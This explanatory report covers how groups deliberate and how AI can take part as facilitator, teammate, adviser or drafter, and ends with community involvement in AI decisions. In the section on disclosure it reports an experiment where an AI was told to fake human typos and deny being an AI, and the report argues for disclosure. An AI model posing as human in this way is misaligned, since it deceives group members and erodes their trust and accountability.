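# How groups deliberate and decide when AI takes part

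## How groups reach decisions, and where AI enters

In committees, juries, grant panels, hospital teams and company boards, several people settle on one course of action and answer for it together. Most of these groups deliberate first. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and information before they decide, whether by voting or by talking until everyone agrees. Some public bodies have built formal institutions for it, such as citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected and broadly representative group hears evidence on a public question and works out recommendations. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide.

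Groups of all these kinds have begun using AI in their discussions, mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a discussion and write contributions to it. An LLM can summarize an hour of talk in seconds, invite a silent member to speak, argue against the favourite option, or draft a statement for everyone to sign. How much this adds depends on what people already do well and badly when they decide without AI.

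### Why a group can do better than its members

The most obvious advantage of deciding as a group is that members can combine what they know. A nurse, a pharmacist and a surgeon each know things about a patient that the other two do not, and a decision that draws on all of this knowledge is better informed than one any of them could make alone.

Groups also gain accuracy by averaging estimates that people form separately, because some err high and others low, and these errors partly cancel. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, describe Francis Galton's study of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of the entries was closer to the true weight than the winning guess. Errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent, since averaging does not remove a mistake that everyone shares.

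Discussion can expose bad reasons, which averaging opinions cannot do. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, 10–20% of people working alone find the answer, compared with about 70% of groups. Bang and Frith attribute much of the success of open discussion to members testing the evidence behind each opinion. A well-argued view also tends to sway people more than one merely stated with confidence.

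Discussion can also give more weight to the members with better evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three students judging a suspect. One is 76% sure the suspect is innocent, and the other two lean towards guilt but are only 51% sure. A majority vote would find the suspect guilty. If the three formed their views from separate evidence, the right way to combine them is to multiply the odds. The first student's odds for innocence are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2 to 1, and each of the others divides them by only 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. The result is odds of roughly 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the suspect is innocent. In a small experiment, seven groups of three judged whether coloured disks came from a fair or a biased coin. Real discussions were as accurate as this formula, and majority voting was less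 accurate. The groups still weighted their members somewhat more equally than the formula would, so the most confident member had less influence than the evidence warranted.

### What goes wrong in discussion

In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn promoted brainstorming by claiming that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal" groups, in which the same number of people worked separately and the researchers pooled their ideas, removing duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reviewed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two. Nominal groups also scored higher on total quality, which rises with the number of ideas, but other measures of quality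 showed no consistent pattern.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find the cause. One possible cause was free riding (also called social loafing), in which people put in less effort because the group pools its output and nobody can tell who did what. Members produced more when told that the researchers would assess each of them individually, but a large gap between groups and individuals remained. Another possible cause, fear of being judged, reduced output among people working alone, but a further experiment did not show that it explained the group deficit. Most of the loss came from production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time. Someone waiting for a turn may forget an idea or drop it because it no longer seems original, and listening to others interrupts their own thinking. A group can therefore lose ideas even when its meeting feels busy and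 cooperative. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed that the delay between having an idea and voicing it disrupts the thinking itself.

Fear of judgement matters more once the task moves from listing ideas to disagreeing about them. In Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments, one real participant sat among actors who all gave the same wrong answer. Bang and Frith report that the participants went along with the actors about 40% of the time. Differences in rank make this worse. The same review mentions plane crashes and surgical errors in which junior staff kept a valid concern to themselves, or raised it and got no response from their seniors. Members may also copy one another because they assume the others know something. Either way, the group can reach premature consensus, settling on an early favourite before anyone has examined the alternatives.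 In his study of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" for an extreme version of this.

One more failure needs no fear, laziness or deference at all. Groups spend their time on what everyone already knows.

### A small hidden profile

Suppose three people must choose between two sites for a clinic, and every advantage counts equally. All three know that site B is near the bus station and has low rent. Site A needs no repairs, is in a neighbourhood with no other clinic, and has an owner who will sign a long lease, but each person knows only one of these advantages, and no two know the same one.

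| Who | Good points known for A | Good points known for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 (no repairs) | 2 | B |
| Second member | 1 (no clinic nearby) | 2 | B |
| Third member | 1 (long lease) | 2 | B |
| All three, pooled | 3 | 2 | A |

Each member knows one fact in favor of site A and two in favor of site B, so all three vote for B, the worse site. Weighting the votes by confidence would not help because the three opinions rest largely on the same two facts, as Meyen and colleagues point out for a criminal case with the same structure. The members can learn that three facts favor A and two favor B only by sharing what they know. In a hidden profile, as psychologists call this kind of task, the best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each holds alone.

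Discussion often fails to fix this, though in principle a minute would be enough. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave two reasons. The first is that a fact known to everyone is more likely to come up, since any member might mention it. If each member has a 50% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and a fact known to only one comes up half the time. On average the clinic committee would hear 1.75 points for B and 1.5 for A, so the discussion would still favour B, the wrong option. All three points for A would come up in only one meeting in eight. The second reason, which this calculation leaves out, is that people tend to recall and mention facts that favour the option they already prefer. Since everyone on the committee prefers B, this would tilt the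 discussion further towards B.

In their experiment, groups of four students chose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and each rival had four. When every member read the full profiles, 15 of 18 groups chose A. When the researchers split the information so that each member saw only two of A's eight strengths but all of A's weaknesses, 7 of 38 groups chose A. The members of each group still had all the information between them, and the instructions had warned that members' information might differ. Discussion tended to strengthen the mistaken preference. In the condition designed to create early agreement on B, 61% of members preferred B before discussion and 75% afterwards. All seven groups that chose A started with at least two members who already favoured A.

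Later work supports this. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when every member had all of it. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. In these tasks, "best" means best supported by the facts the group holds. Real committees have no answer key, their facts differ in importance, and some of their disagreements are about values, where there may be nothing to pool. Still, groups also fail to combine what they know when the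 stakes are high. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that several US agencies each held clues to the plot but none put them all together.

### Help with the process and help with the content

An outsider could help the clinic committee by asking each member to write down everything they know about both sites before anyone states a preference. Or they could tell the committee that site A has a long lease on offer and say they would choose it. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, call the first a process intervention and the second a content intervention. Process interventions structure the discussion with an agenda, time limits, turns to speak or a recap. Content interventions add facts, interpretations, opinions or recommendations.

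Process help is appealing largely because the helper doesn't need to know the answer. It can reduce blocking, draw out a quiet member and slow down a hasty consensus, while the members still weigh the options themselves. Content help can supply a fact that nobody in the room knows, but it can also be wrong, and a group that has deferred to it may no longer have the independent view it needs to notice the error.

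The boundary between facilitating a discussion and contributing to its content is not sharp, and recaps blur it most. Suppose that after ten minutes the clinic committee has mentioned the bus station, the rent and the long lease. An accurate recap would list two points for B and one for A, repeating the bias of the discussion in a tidier form. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) warns that summaries can become an "official" framing of what matters, and that people may defer to an AI that speaks aloud or hold back their disagreement. Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. Córdova and colleagues count a message presenting an alternative option as facilitation, while Alsobay and colleagues' definition treats introducing a new perspective as content.

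### The roles an AI can take

Researchers have not settled on a list of roles for AI in group decisions. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decision-making with LLMs and found 17 roles, including second opinion, counterargument and consensus generator. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) lists only four for group discussion: moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. Six roles are enough to follow a decision from start to finish.

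| Role | What the AI does | In the clinic committee |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Manages the discussion without arguing for an option of its own | Invites the member who has not yet spoken about site A |
| Teammate | Contributes ideas and opinions as a member of the group | Proposes a third site and makes a case for it |
| Adviser | Supplies facts, a prediction or a recommendation for the group to weigh | Estimates how many patients each site would attract |
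| Devil's advocate | Argues against the option the group is settling on | Sets out what could go wrong at site B |
| Drafter | Writes a joint statement from what members have said | Prepares the committee's letter explaining its choice |
| Private partner | Works with one person before the meeting | Helps a member put an objection into words |

The facilitator works mainly on the process, while the teammate, the adviser and the devil's advocate contribute content. The drafter also contributes partly to content, even though the role looks secretarial, because it decides which views go into a joint text and how to word them. One system can also change roles during a meeting, such as from summarizing the discussion to recommending an option, and members may not notice.

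A group might give an AI the role of devil's advocate because the role can cause problems when a person fills it. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a human devil's advocate made better hidden-profile decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people also argue weakly for things they do not believe. An AI has no friendships in the group to protect, but its detachment is also a drawback. When students and researchers worked together on designs for *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one participant linked the limited authority of an AI's advice to its inability to take responsibility for its suggestions.

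### Support and displacement

AI input supports a group when it helps people say, think through or judge something themselves. It displaces human input when it replaces speech, thinking or judgement that would otherwise have occurred. For example, an AI that voices a concern displaces human input if a member was about to raise it and now stays quiet, but not if nobody would have raised it. The same message can have either effect, so its wording alone is not enough to classify it.

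Speech, thinking and authority can each go missing while the other two stay put:

- *Speech.* A member has worked out an objection and will vote on it, but lets an AI write and post it. The reasoning and the vote are still the member's own, yet the others never hear the objection in that person's words.
- *Thinking.* A member asks an AI which site is better, then presents its reasons to the committee and votes accordingly. The committee hears a human voice and counts a human vote, although the AI did the weighing.
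- *Authority.* The members argue the case thoroughly and favour site A. The AI's score puts B first, and the chair treats the score as final. Everyone spoke and everyone thought, but the people in the room did not make the decision.

A meeting can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, equal speaking time is not evidence that members thought for themselves.

Chwalisz and colleagues make a similar distinction, borrowed from David Krakauer, between tools that strengthen a human capacity and tools that substitute for it. They class live translation as strengthening because it lets people engage directly with what others said, and an AI that weighs competing perspectives on citizens' behalf as substituting. They add that context can change which category a tool belongs to. Some substitution is welcome. For example, a human facilitator who no longer has to take notes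 can pay attention to the people in the room.

Whether displacement matters also depends on what the group wants from its discussion. If the clinic committee cares only about choosing the better site, an AI that reliably names site A is enough. But groups often want more than the right answer. Bang and Frith report that people who have solved a problem together can carry the method into later work on their own. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, draw on research on decision-making to point out that people who must live with a decision may ask for a process that seems fair and transparent as well as a defensible result. The claim for deliberation is stronger in public life. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes it as a long-standing promise of democratic legitimacy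 through reasoned public exchange. Chwalisz and colleagues regard assemblies as places where citizens practise listening, reasoning and reaching a shared judgement, abilities that weaken without use. These benefits matter less for some decisions, such as choosing the music for a gym, where Jannach and colleagues suggest that simpler, less interactive methods may serve better.

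## Choosing a role for the AI

Before a group picks a tool, it has to decide whether AI should take part and in what role, which depends on what the decision requires. The clinic committee may mainly need accuracy, because one site will serve patients better. It may need speed, if the lease offer expires on Friday, or access, if one member follows the discussion in a second language. If local taxes pay for the clinic, the committee also needs legitimacy, meaning that residents who dislike the result can still accept how the committee reached it. If the same three people will run the clinic, they need to understand the choice well enough to defend it and adapt it later.

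These needs conflict. An AI that writes out the committee's reasoning in a minute helps meet the Friday deadline but gives the members less practice in explaining their own choice.

### Strengthening or substituting

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, published a test for this conflict in July 2026. In that paper, Chwalisz and colleagues propose imagining that the group loses the tool and asking what people can still do. Someone who has trained on an abacus can do arithmetic without one, so the abacus has strengthened an ability. If the ability fades once the tool is gone, the tool was substituting for it. They apply the test to seven capacities that deliberation uses, and give contrasting AI uses for each. Three of the seven pairs are:

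| Capacity | AI use that substitutes | AI use that strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection (examining one's own values and beliefs) | A chatbot infers a participant's position from demographic data | Structured questions before the meeting get participants to state their values and notice tensions in their own reasoning |
| Dialogue (listening, responding and giving reasons) | An AI drafts a polished contribution that the participant presents as their own | A private prompt asks participants which value or experience they are drawing on |
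| Imagination (picturing alternatives in enough detail to discuss them) | The group asks a model what the future could look like and debates its answer | The group searches an AI index of earlier attempts and similar projects |

Chwalisz and colleagues see almost no loss in having AI handle transcription, captioning and scheduling, because doing these tasks doesn't make anyone a better citizen. If AI writes the first draft of a summary, participants lose something they could have learned from writing it, but the effort saved may be worth that loss if they go on to question the draft. Chwalisz and colleagues object most to handing AI the work of making sense of what people said or facing someone who disagrees, because without that work there is no deliberation.

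The test is hard to run, and few of these tools have been through it, so Chwalisz and colleagues mostly sort them by reasoning about their likely effects. A tool can also weaken one ability while making another possible, as a calculator does for people who move on to harder mathematics. Chwalisz and colleagues leave open the case where an AI produces a measurably better recommendation and the participants understand why it is better but could not have produced it themselves. This may be easy for a safety board to accept, but it is much harder for an assembly whose purpose includes civic practice.

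The opposing case concerns meetings that would otherwise get no help. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that assemblies are slow and expensive, and technologists and funders promote AI as a way to make deliberation cheaper and more widely available. A tenants' association can rarely pay for a professional facilitator or an interpreter. If an AI shares out the speaking time there, it replaces nobody, and a member who would have stayed silent may speak.

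This argument is good where the alternative is nothing, but weaker where an organization already pays for facilitators and may drop them once a cheap substitute exists. Local distrust of AI can also spread to the whole process. Chwalisz and colleagues compare this with electronic voting, which works but hasn't been adopted in many places because people don't trust it. And if cost were all that mattered, the best option would be to leave people out. Some companies already build synthetic populations from behavioural data and query them to estimate what a public "would" think. That may be useful market research, but it doesn't involve people listening to each other or changing their minds. A fair trial of cheap AI help would compare assisted meetings with similar unassisted ones, then watch both groups run a later meeting without the AI.

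### When AI joins as a teammate

An AI teammate competes directly with people for the group's time and attention. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 179 undergraduates. In 37 teams there were three people, and in another 37 there were two people and a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes to agree over text chat on a ranking of 15 salvaged items by their usefulness for survival after a crash landing.

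The AI sent about as many messages as the students, but its messages were nearly three times as long, even though it was told to keep its replies short. It was also repetitive, averaging 0.45 on a measure of how much new information a speaker adds, compared with 0.58 for its human teammates. It used more words associated with leadership and planning, said "we" more often and "I" less often, and was seldom polite. The people working with it used more social language than people in all-human teams, which Choi and colleagues interpret as a division of labour in which the AI drove the task while the humans looked after relationships.

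The AI also scored higher than its human teammates on a measure of overall participation. But Choi and colleagues found no significant difference between students in mixed and all-human teams in how much they responded to what their teammates said.

Repetition matters because groups already spend too much time on what everyone knows. An AI that has read only the task sheet and the chat has no private facts to add, such as details about the clinic's landlord or the bus timetable. It can rephrase what members have said, which gives them more to read. Survival exercises cannot show whether this keeps members from sharing facts that only some of them know, because every member starts with the same information.

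Some evidence suggests that people talk less when an AI talks more. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams in which an AI agent held the "ThrustPilot" role. The agent communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates, while people in all-human teams communicated more in every role. The paper suggests that reduced communication may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance. Steering a vehicle together requires quick coordination more than argument, so the result may not apply to a committee.

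GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may be better at keeping replies short. A group can also limit how often the AI contributes, but neither fix gives the AI facts it lacks.

### How AI changes the way people talk to each other

An AI can affect conversations it takes no part in. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked 97 people to answer five customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT 4o. Instructions hidden from the participants made the chatbot's suggestions either warm or formal. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

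People reuse words from any task they have just done, so the researchers compared each remark with the words the participant's own chatbot had used and, as a baseline, with the words someone in the other group had seen. On average, a remark shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other version, or about one extra borrowed word in every five remarks. The effect is small, but it lasted into a later spoken conversation with a person.

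In a second experiment, 20 teams (69 people) worked on a puzzle for 40 minutes over video calls, with a voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master". The assistant played recorded messages at fixed times and did not use a language model. Some messages were helpful and some were not, and the voice sounded either human or robotic. Teams still picked up its names for objects in the puzzle, most strongly when it was helpful and sounded human. They also talked more about whatever it had just mentioned, although 77% of participants did not see it as a member of the team.

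For a group weighing options, an AI's effect on attention matters more than the words the group borrows from it. If an AI brings up the rent at site B, the committee will probably discuss it and have less time for the lease at site A. Printed instructions would probably have a similar influence, as Riedl and colleagues acknowledge, but a chair can read those before the meeting and cannot read in advance everything an LLM will write. Since a recording was enough to redirect these teams, better models are unlikely to solve the problem.

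In the same experiment, judging by their use of words such as "we", teams were most cohesive when the assistant was unhelpful and sounded robotic, as if they had united against it. An unhelpful assistant with a human voice seemed to reduce cohesion. These results are at most suggestive because only five teams used each version of the assistant.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, raises the same possibility. It followed 17 student teams (48 students) through five weekly sessions with an AI teammate built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The software limited the AI to about 30% of the turns so that it would not crowd out the students. In nine teams, the AI challenged quick agreement with what-if questions. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions the group had overlooked, without proposing solutions.

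Students found the inclusive AI less helpful than the other AI in every session that the researchers analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet teams that worked with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end. The AI's invitations may have slowly changed how members treated each other. But the teams that rated the AI least helpful improved most, so the students may instead have bonded while putting up with an AI they found useless. The study had no all-human teams, so it is unclear whether either AI was better than none.

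Students expressed less agreement and used less social language when replying to the AI than when replying to each other, so a lively exchange with the AI is a poor substitute for one between people. Within the same team, members also rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. A group that chooses its AI by asking members how helpful it was may therefore end up with the long-winded teammate that Choi and colleagues describe.

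### Why output can rise while people talk less

The strongest case for AI partners comes from production work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The AI could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an ad.

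In Ju and Aral's study, people paired with AI produced 50% more ads per worker than people paired with each other, but not more per team. The study's totals work out to roughly 5.8 ads for a person with an AI and 7.6 for two people, or 3.8 each. Independent raters scored the human-AI pairs' text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and their images slightly lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, both groups' ads performed about equally well overall. The human-AI pairs' text also varied less from one ad to the next.

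People with an AI partner also sent 56% more messages, but all of these went to the AI. Each "human–AI team" had only one human, so the design ruled out conversation between people from the start. People mostly directed the AI. A larger share of their messages dealt with the task, a smaller share was social, and they made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves.

Output can rise under these conditions for several reasons. The AI drafts text almost instantly, so the person can spend the time on instructions and choices. A person working with AI also has nobody to persuade, whereas both partners in the human pairs had to confirm each ad before it counted, much as committee members have to agree on a decision. Finally, an ad can succeed whether or not two people understand why they chose its headline, so the experiment's measures of output would not detect the loss of that understanding.

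Some of the gain may have little to do with AI. In the brainstorming experiments that Diehl and Stroebe reviewed, people often produced more when they worked separately than when they had to share a conversation. Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so they cannot separate the AI's help from the time saved by not having a human partner. Some human conversation may also have helped, since human pairs with a larger share of social and emotional messages tended to produce more ads.

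A clinic committee has to make one decision, which its members must then explain to residents. Making it 50% faster helps little if the pharmacist never hears the nurse's objection as a result. But for a team that needs forty versions of a leaflet by the afternoon, Ju and Aral's results are a good reason to give each person an AI and let people choose among the drafts.

### Telling members that a teammate is an AI

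If an AI joins as a member, the group should know. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, a study of 905 participants, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) found that people often cannot tell on their own. The researchers formed three-member text chats with no AI, one AI or two, and told nobody that AI might be present. They instructed the model, which the paper's main text does not name, to make small spelling mistakes, mention everyday human experiences and deny being an AI if anyone asked.

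After ten minutes of chat, participants labelled 31% of their AI teammates as AI and 52% as human. They also labelled 28% of their human teammates as AI, so a human teammate was almost as likely to be labelled AI as an AI teammate was.

Whether the AI was supportive or contrarian affected the group. In teams of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to speak up or admit a mistake, by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with all-human teams. Raters who did not know which teams included AI also scored discussions with a contrarian AI almost 0.9 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised the quality of discussion by about 0.6 standard deviations and made no clear difference to psychological safety.

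The contrarian AI's one advantage was on a survival task with an expert answer, where people who had worked with one such AI improved their individual rankings more than people from all-human teams did. But the instructions also told the AI to be "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and occasionally annoyed, so the experiment can't separate the effects of disagreement from those of rudeness. A polite devil's advocate might keep the benefit without making people feel as bad.

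Whether people recognize an AI partner depends on the setting. Ju and Aral also did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, yet 94.5% of those working with one identified it. These participants had 40 minutes instead of ten, and they could watch the AI insert whole blocks of text into the ad. Participants with human partners were often suspicious too, and only 57.4% of them correctly believed that their partner was human.

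Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because the effects of the AI's manner persisted after they accounted for how well each participant could tell AI from human. This is good evidence that guessing correctly gives little protection against those effects, but weaker evidence about disclosure, since neither experiment compared participants who were told in advance with participants who were not. Someone who knows from the start that "Kevin" is an AI instructed to disagree may take his remarks less personally than someone who begins to wonder halfway through.

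Disclosure can do some harm. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who suspected that AI had written a message were less satisfied, even when the AI improved communication. But secrecy does more harm than disclosure in a group that has to answer for its decision. Members cannot ask who configured a teammate they believe to be human, and once they suspect hidden AI, they may start to discount real colleagues. A useful disclosure names the AI participant, describes its role and the manner it has been told to adopt, and says who wrote those instructions. The group should still choose the manner with care, because a dismissive teammate is unpleasant to work with even when it is labeled as AI.

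### Matching the role to the decision

No experiment described here compared all six roles on the same decision, so the guide below is a judgement based on uneven evidence. In this guide, the teammate role needs the most justification, because an AI teammate takes up more of the conversation than an AI in any other role and its benefits are clearest in work that needs little agreement. Teams in risk-assessment workshops have also preferred AI as a facilitator or expert.

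| Kind of decision | Main need | Role to try first | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members hold different facts, and one option is better than the rest | Accuracy | Facilitator that draws out what each member knows, with an adviser for facts that nobody has | A teammate that keeps restating shared facts |
| The group needs many drafts or ideas quickly, and can discard most of them | Speed | A teammate for each person, with people choosing the results | Treating a high count as evidence of variety |
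| Some members face barriers of language, hearing or confidence | Access | Translation or captioning, and a private partner for preparation | Polished contributions that members did not work out themselves |
| The decision binds people outside the room | Legitimacy | Openly identified facilitator or note-taker, with people giving the reasons | An undisclosed AI member, or simulated people in place of real ones |
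| Members must carry out the decision or explain it later | Understanding and ownership | Private partner that asks questions, or a courteous devil's advocate | A drafter that supplies the reasoning |
| The choice is minor and easy to reverse | Little effort | No AI, and a quick vote | A process that takes longer than the choice deserves |

Most decisions fall into more than one row. The clinic committee needs accuracy, legitimacy and members who can explain their choice, and it needs speed only because of the Friday deadline. It could use AI to caption the meeting and to prompt each member for facts that the others may not have, and ask an adviser for patient estimates. The three members would then compare the sites and write their reasons themselves. If they run out of time, they would lose less understanding by asking the owner of site A for another week than by handing the comparison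 to an AI.

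## Involving the people the decision affects

The clinic committee has three members, but its choice of site will affect many people who have no vote. Patients will travel there, neighbours will get the traffic, and receptionists will work there. Before the committee meets, with or without an AI, it has to decide which of these people to involve and how much say to give them.

### Who counts as affected

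Affected community members are people who will live with the consequences of a decision, whether or not they have a formal say in it. Most guides use the broader word "stakeholders". *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers of AI systems, defines stakeholders by their interests or rights, their power to influence a decision, and any characteristics that put them at an advantage or make them vulnerable. Both the owner of site B and a patient who cannot drive fit this definition. Influential people are easier to think of and to reach, so they can fill up a list of stakeholders.

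One remedy is to treat potential harm as reason enough to include someone. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) applies several criteria, including power, legitimacy and harm, to an algorithm for diagnosing cancer. Doctors and data scientists qualify because they have expertise and power over the system. Patients have neither, but they qualify because a wrong result could threaten their lives.

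The people an AI system affects are often not its users. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, separates "active" stakeholders, who shape what a system does, from "passive" ones, who bear the effects without contributing to them. When a company screens job candidates with AI, the applicants and their families are passive stakeholders. They may never see the software, so a survey of its users would miss them.

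Listing the affected groups doesn't settle who can speak for each one. Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop of 53 people in *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society*. About half were computing scholars, and half were members or advocates of communities that AI systems had hurt. The authors use "community" for the people who bear most of the harm, and warn that no group is uniform. One patient on the clinic committee cannot represent both a parent with a car and someone who needs weekly treatment and depends on the bus. If there is room for only a few people, it makes sense to start with those who would suffer most from a bad choice and could least easily go elsewhere.

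### Affected people or a random sample

Citizens' assemblies recruit at random instead, and organizers then balance the group by traits such as age and gender. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, traces the two approaches to separate traditions. Community-based research, which developed in fields such as social work and urban planning, aims to give the people most affected more power over decisions. Deliberative democracy is concerned with how a few people can legitimately decide on behalf of everyone. Young wants AI projects to begin with the people most affected, and warns that a random sample may dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake.

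A random sample can leave out everyone a decision would seriously harm. If the decision would seriously harm 2% of a county's residents, the chance that a random sample of 40 residents includes none of them is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Balancing the sample by age and gender helps only if the harm is correlated with age or gender.

The people a decision affects may want incompatible things. Patients may need a clinic on a street that its residents want to keep quiet, and taxpayers elsewhere will fund it either way. A random sample of residents can weigh these claims with less of a personal stake. Affected people are the right group to convene when harm falls heavily on a few, or when the organizer needs to learn what a decision would do to people's lives. A random sample suits decisions that spread burdens widely or set one group's interests against another's. When both conditions hold, the affected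 people can give evidence first and the sample can then deliberate on it.

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, convened an assembly of randomly selected residents to decide how its government should use AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the organizers mailed invitations to thousands of residents and chose a demographically representative group from those who replied. Participants got $500 each, and childcare was available. The organizers also hand-delivered about 250 letters to social service organizations and care providers to reach people who might have no permanent address. The director of Civic Genius, which facilitated the assembly, described this effort in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with AI help.

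Over three weekends the participants questioned experts and wrote proposals. They also acted out scenes, such as a heart attack victim calling an obtuse AI emergency operator. At the end they voted anonymously by phone, and 35 recommendations received the 80% support needed to pass. The assembly asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to keep final decisions with humans, and to create an oversight board that includes community members.

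Accounts of the group's size differ. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40 residents, while KNKX, whose reporter attended, gives 29. The vote on one proposal suggests the lower figure, at least for the final day. The proposal, to use AI as a tool for county employees rather than to replace whole departments or types of job, fell just short with 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40.

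If 29 people did vote, one more vote in favor would have carried the proposal. The assembly was representative of the county, but its speakers included no county employees, whose jobs were at issue and who had the most to lose if the proposal failed. The county said it had kept staff out to protect the independence of the process, but several participants and a council member who had backed the assembly would have liked to hear from staff. Nobody knows whether their testimony would have changed the vote.

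### From being told to being able to refuse

Getting the right people into the room achieves little if nobody has to act on what they say. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens hold. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to engineer support or to correct the participants' attitudes. The other six involve at least some exchange:

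| Rung | What citizens can do | In the clinic decision |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Receive information, with little chance to reply | Residents get a leaflet announcing site B |
| Consultation | Give views, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Residents fill in a survey about both sites |
| Placation | Advise from a few seats, while officials judge the advice | One patient joins a committee that can outvote them |
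| Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | Patients and the committee have to agree on a site |
| Delegated power | Hold the main authority over a plan, or a veto | A patients' panel can reject either site |
| Citizen control | Run the programme | Residents own and manage the clinic |

Arnstein called the first three of these tokenism and the last three citizen power. The difference shows when the committee and the patients disagree. If the committee only consults, it can hear that site B has no step-free entrance and sign the lease anyway. If a patients' panel can reject the site, the committee has to fix the entrance or persuade the panel that it doesn't matter. The committee also has a reason to ask about entrances before it negotiates the lease, when changing course is easier.

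A veto can block site B but cannot put a third site on the agenda, and patients who badly need a clinic may accept a poor one because refusing would leave them with none. A veto can also hurt people who do not hold it. If the neighbours of site A had one, they could block a clinic there to protect their parking, even though patients need treatment. Arnstein acknowledged that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc, but her ladder includes no rule for choosing among groups of citizens. One reasonable rule is to reserve a veto for people facing serious harm that they cannot avoid, and to limit it to the part of the decision that causes the harm.

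On this ladder, the Snohomish assembly was consultation, though Mehr Demokratie reports that the county council agreed in advance to receive the proposals and respond to them. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognized the assembly's work in July, but this did not amount to adopting the proposals. The 80% rule let a minority of participants block other participants' proposals, but gave them no power to block the county's actions.

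The organizers also controlled the agenda. One participant, Jessica Rhodes, told KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental impact of data centres. The facilitators said they had to protect people's time and concentrate on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others then wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators included the recommendations in an appendix. A group that wants to know what affected people care about should leave time for them to raise their own topics.

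### Running a community assessment

Public bodies that are new to involving affected people will mostly begin with consultation, and they can follow a published procedure. In May 2026 the research institute Data & Society, with the GovAI Coalition of public agencies, released the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* after 18 months of pilots. It is for city staff who are considering an AI system but lack a large technical team to test it. Young was project director of the lab that developed the toolkit, so it starts with the people affected. For example, suppose the clinic has opened and its managers want an AI to read appointment requests and decide whom to see first.

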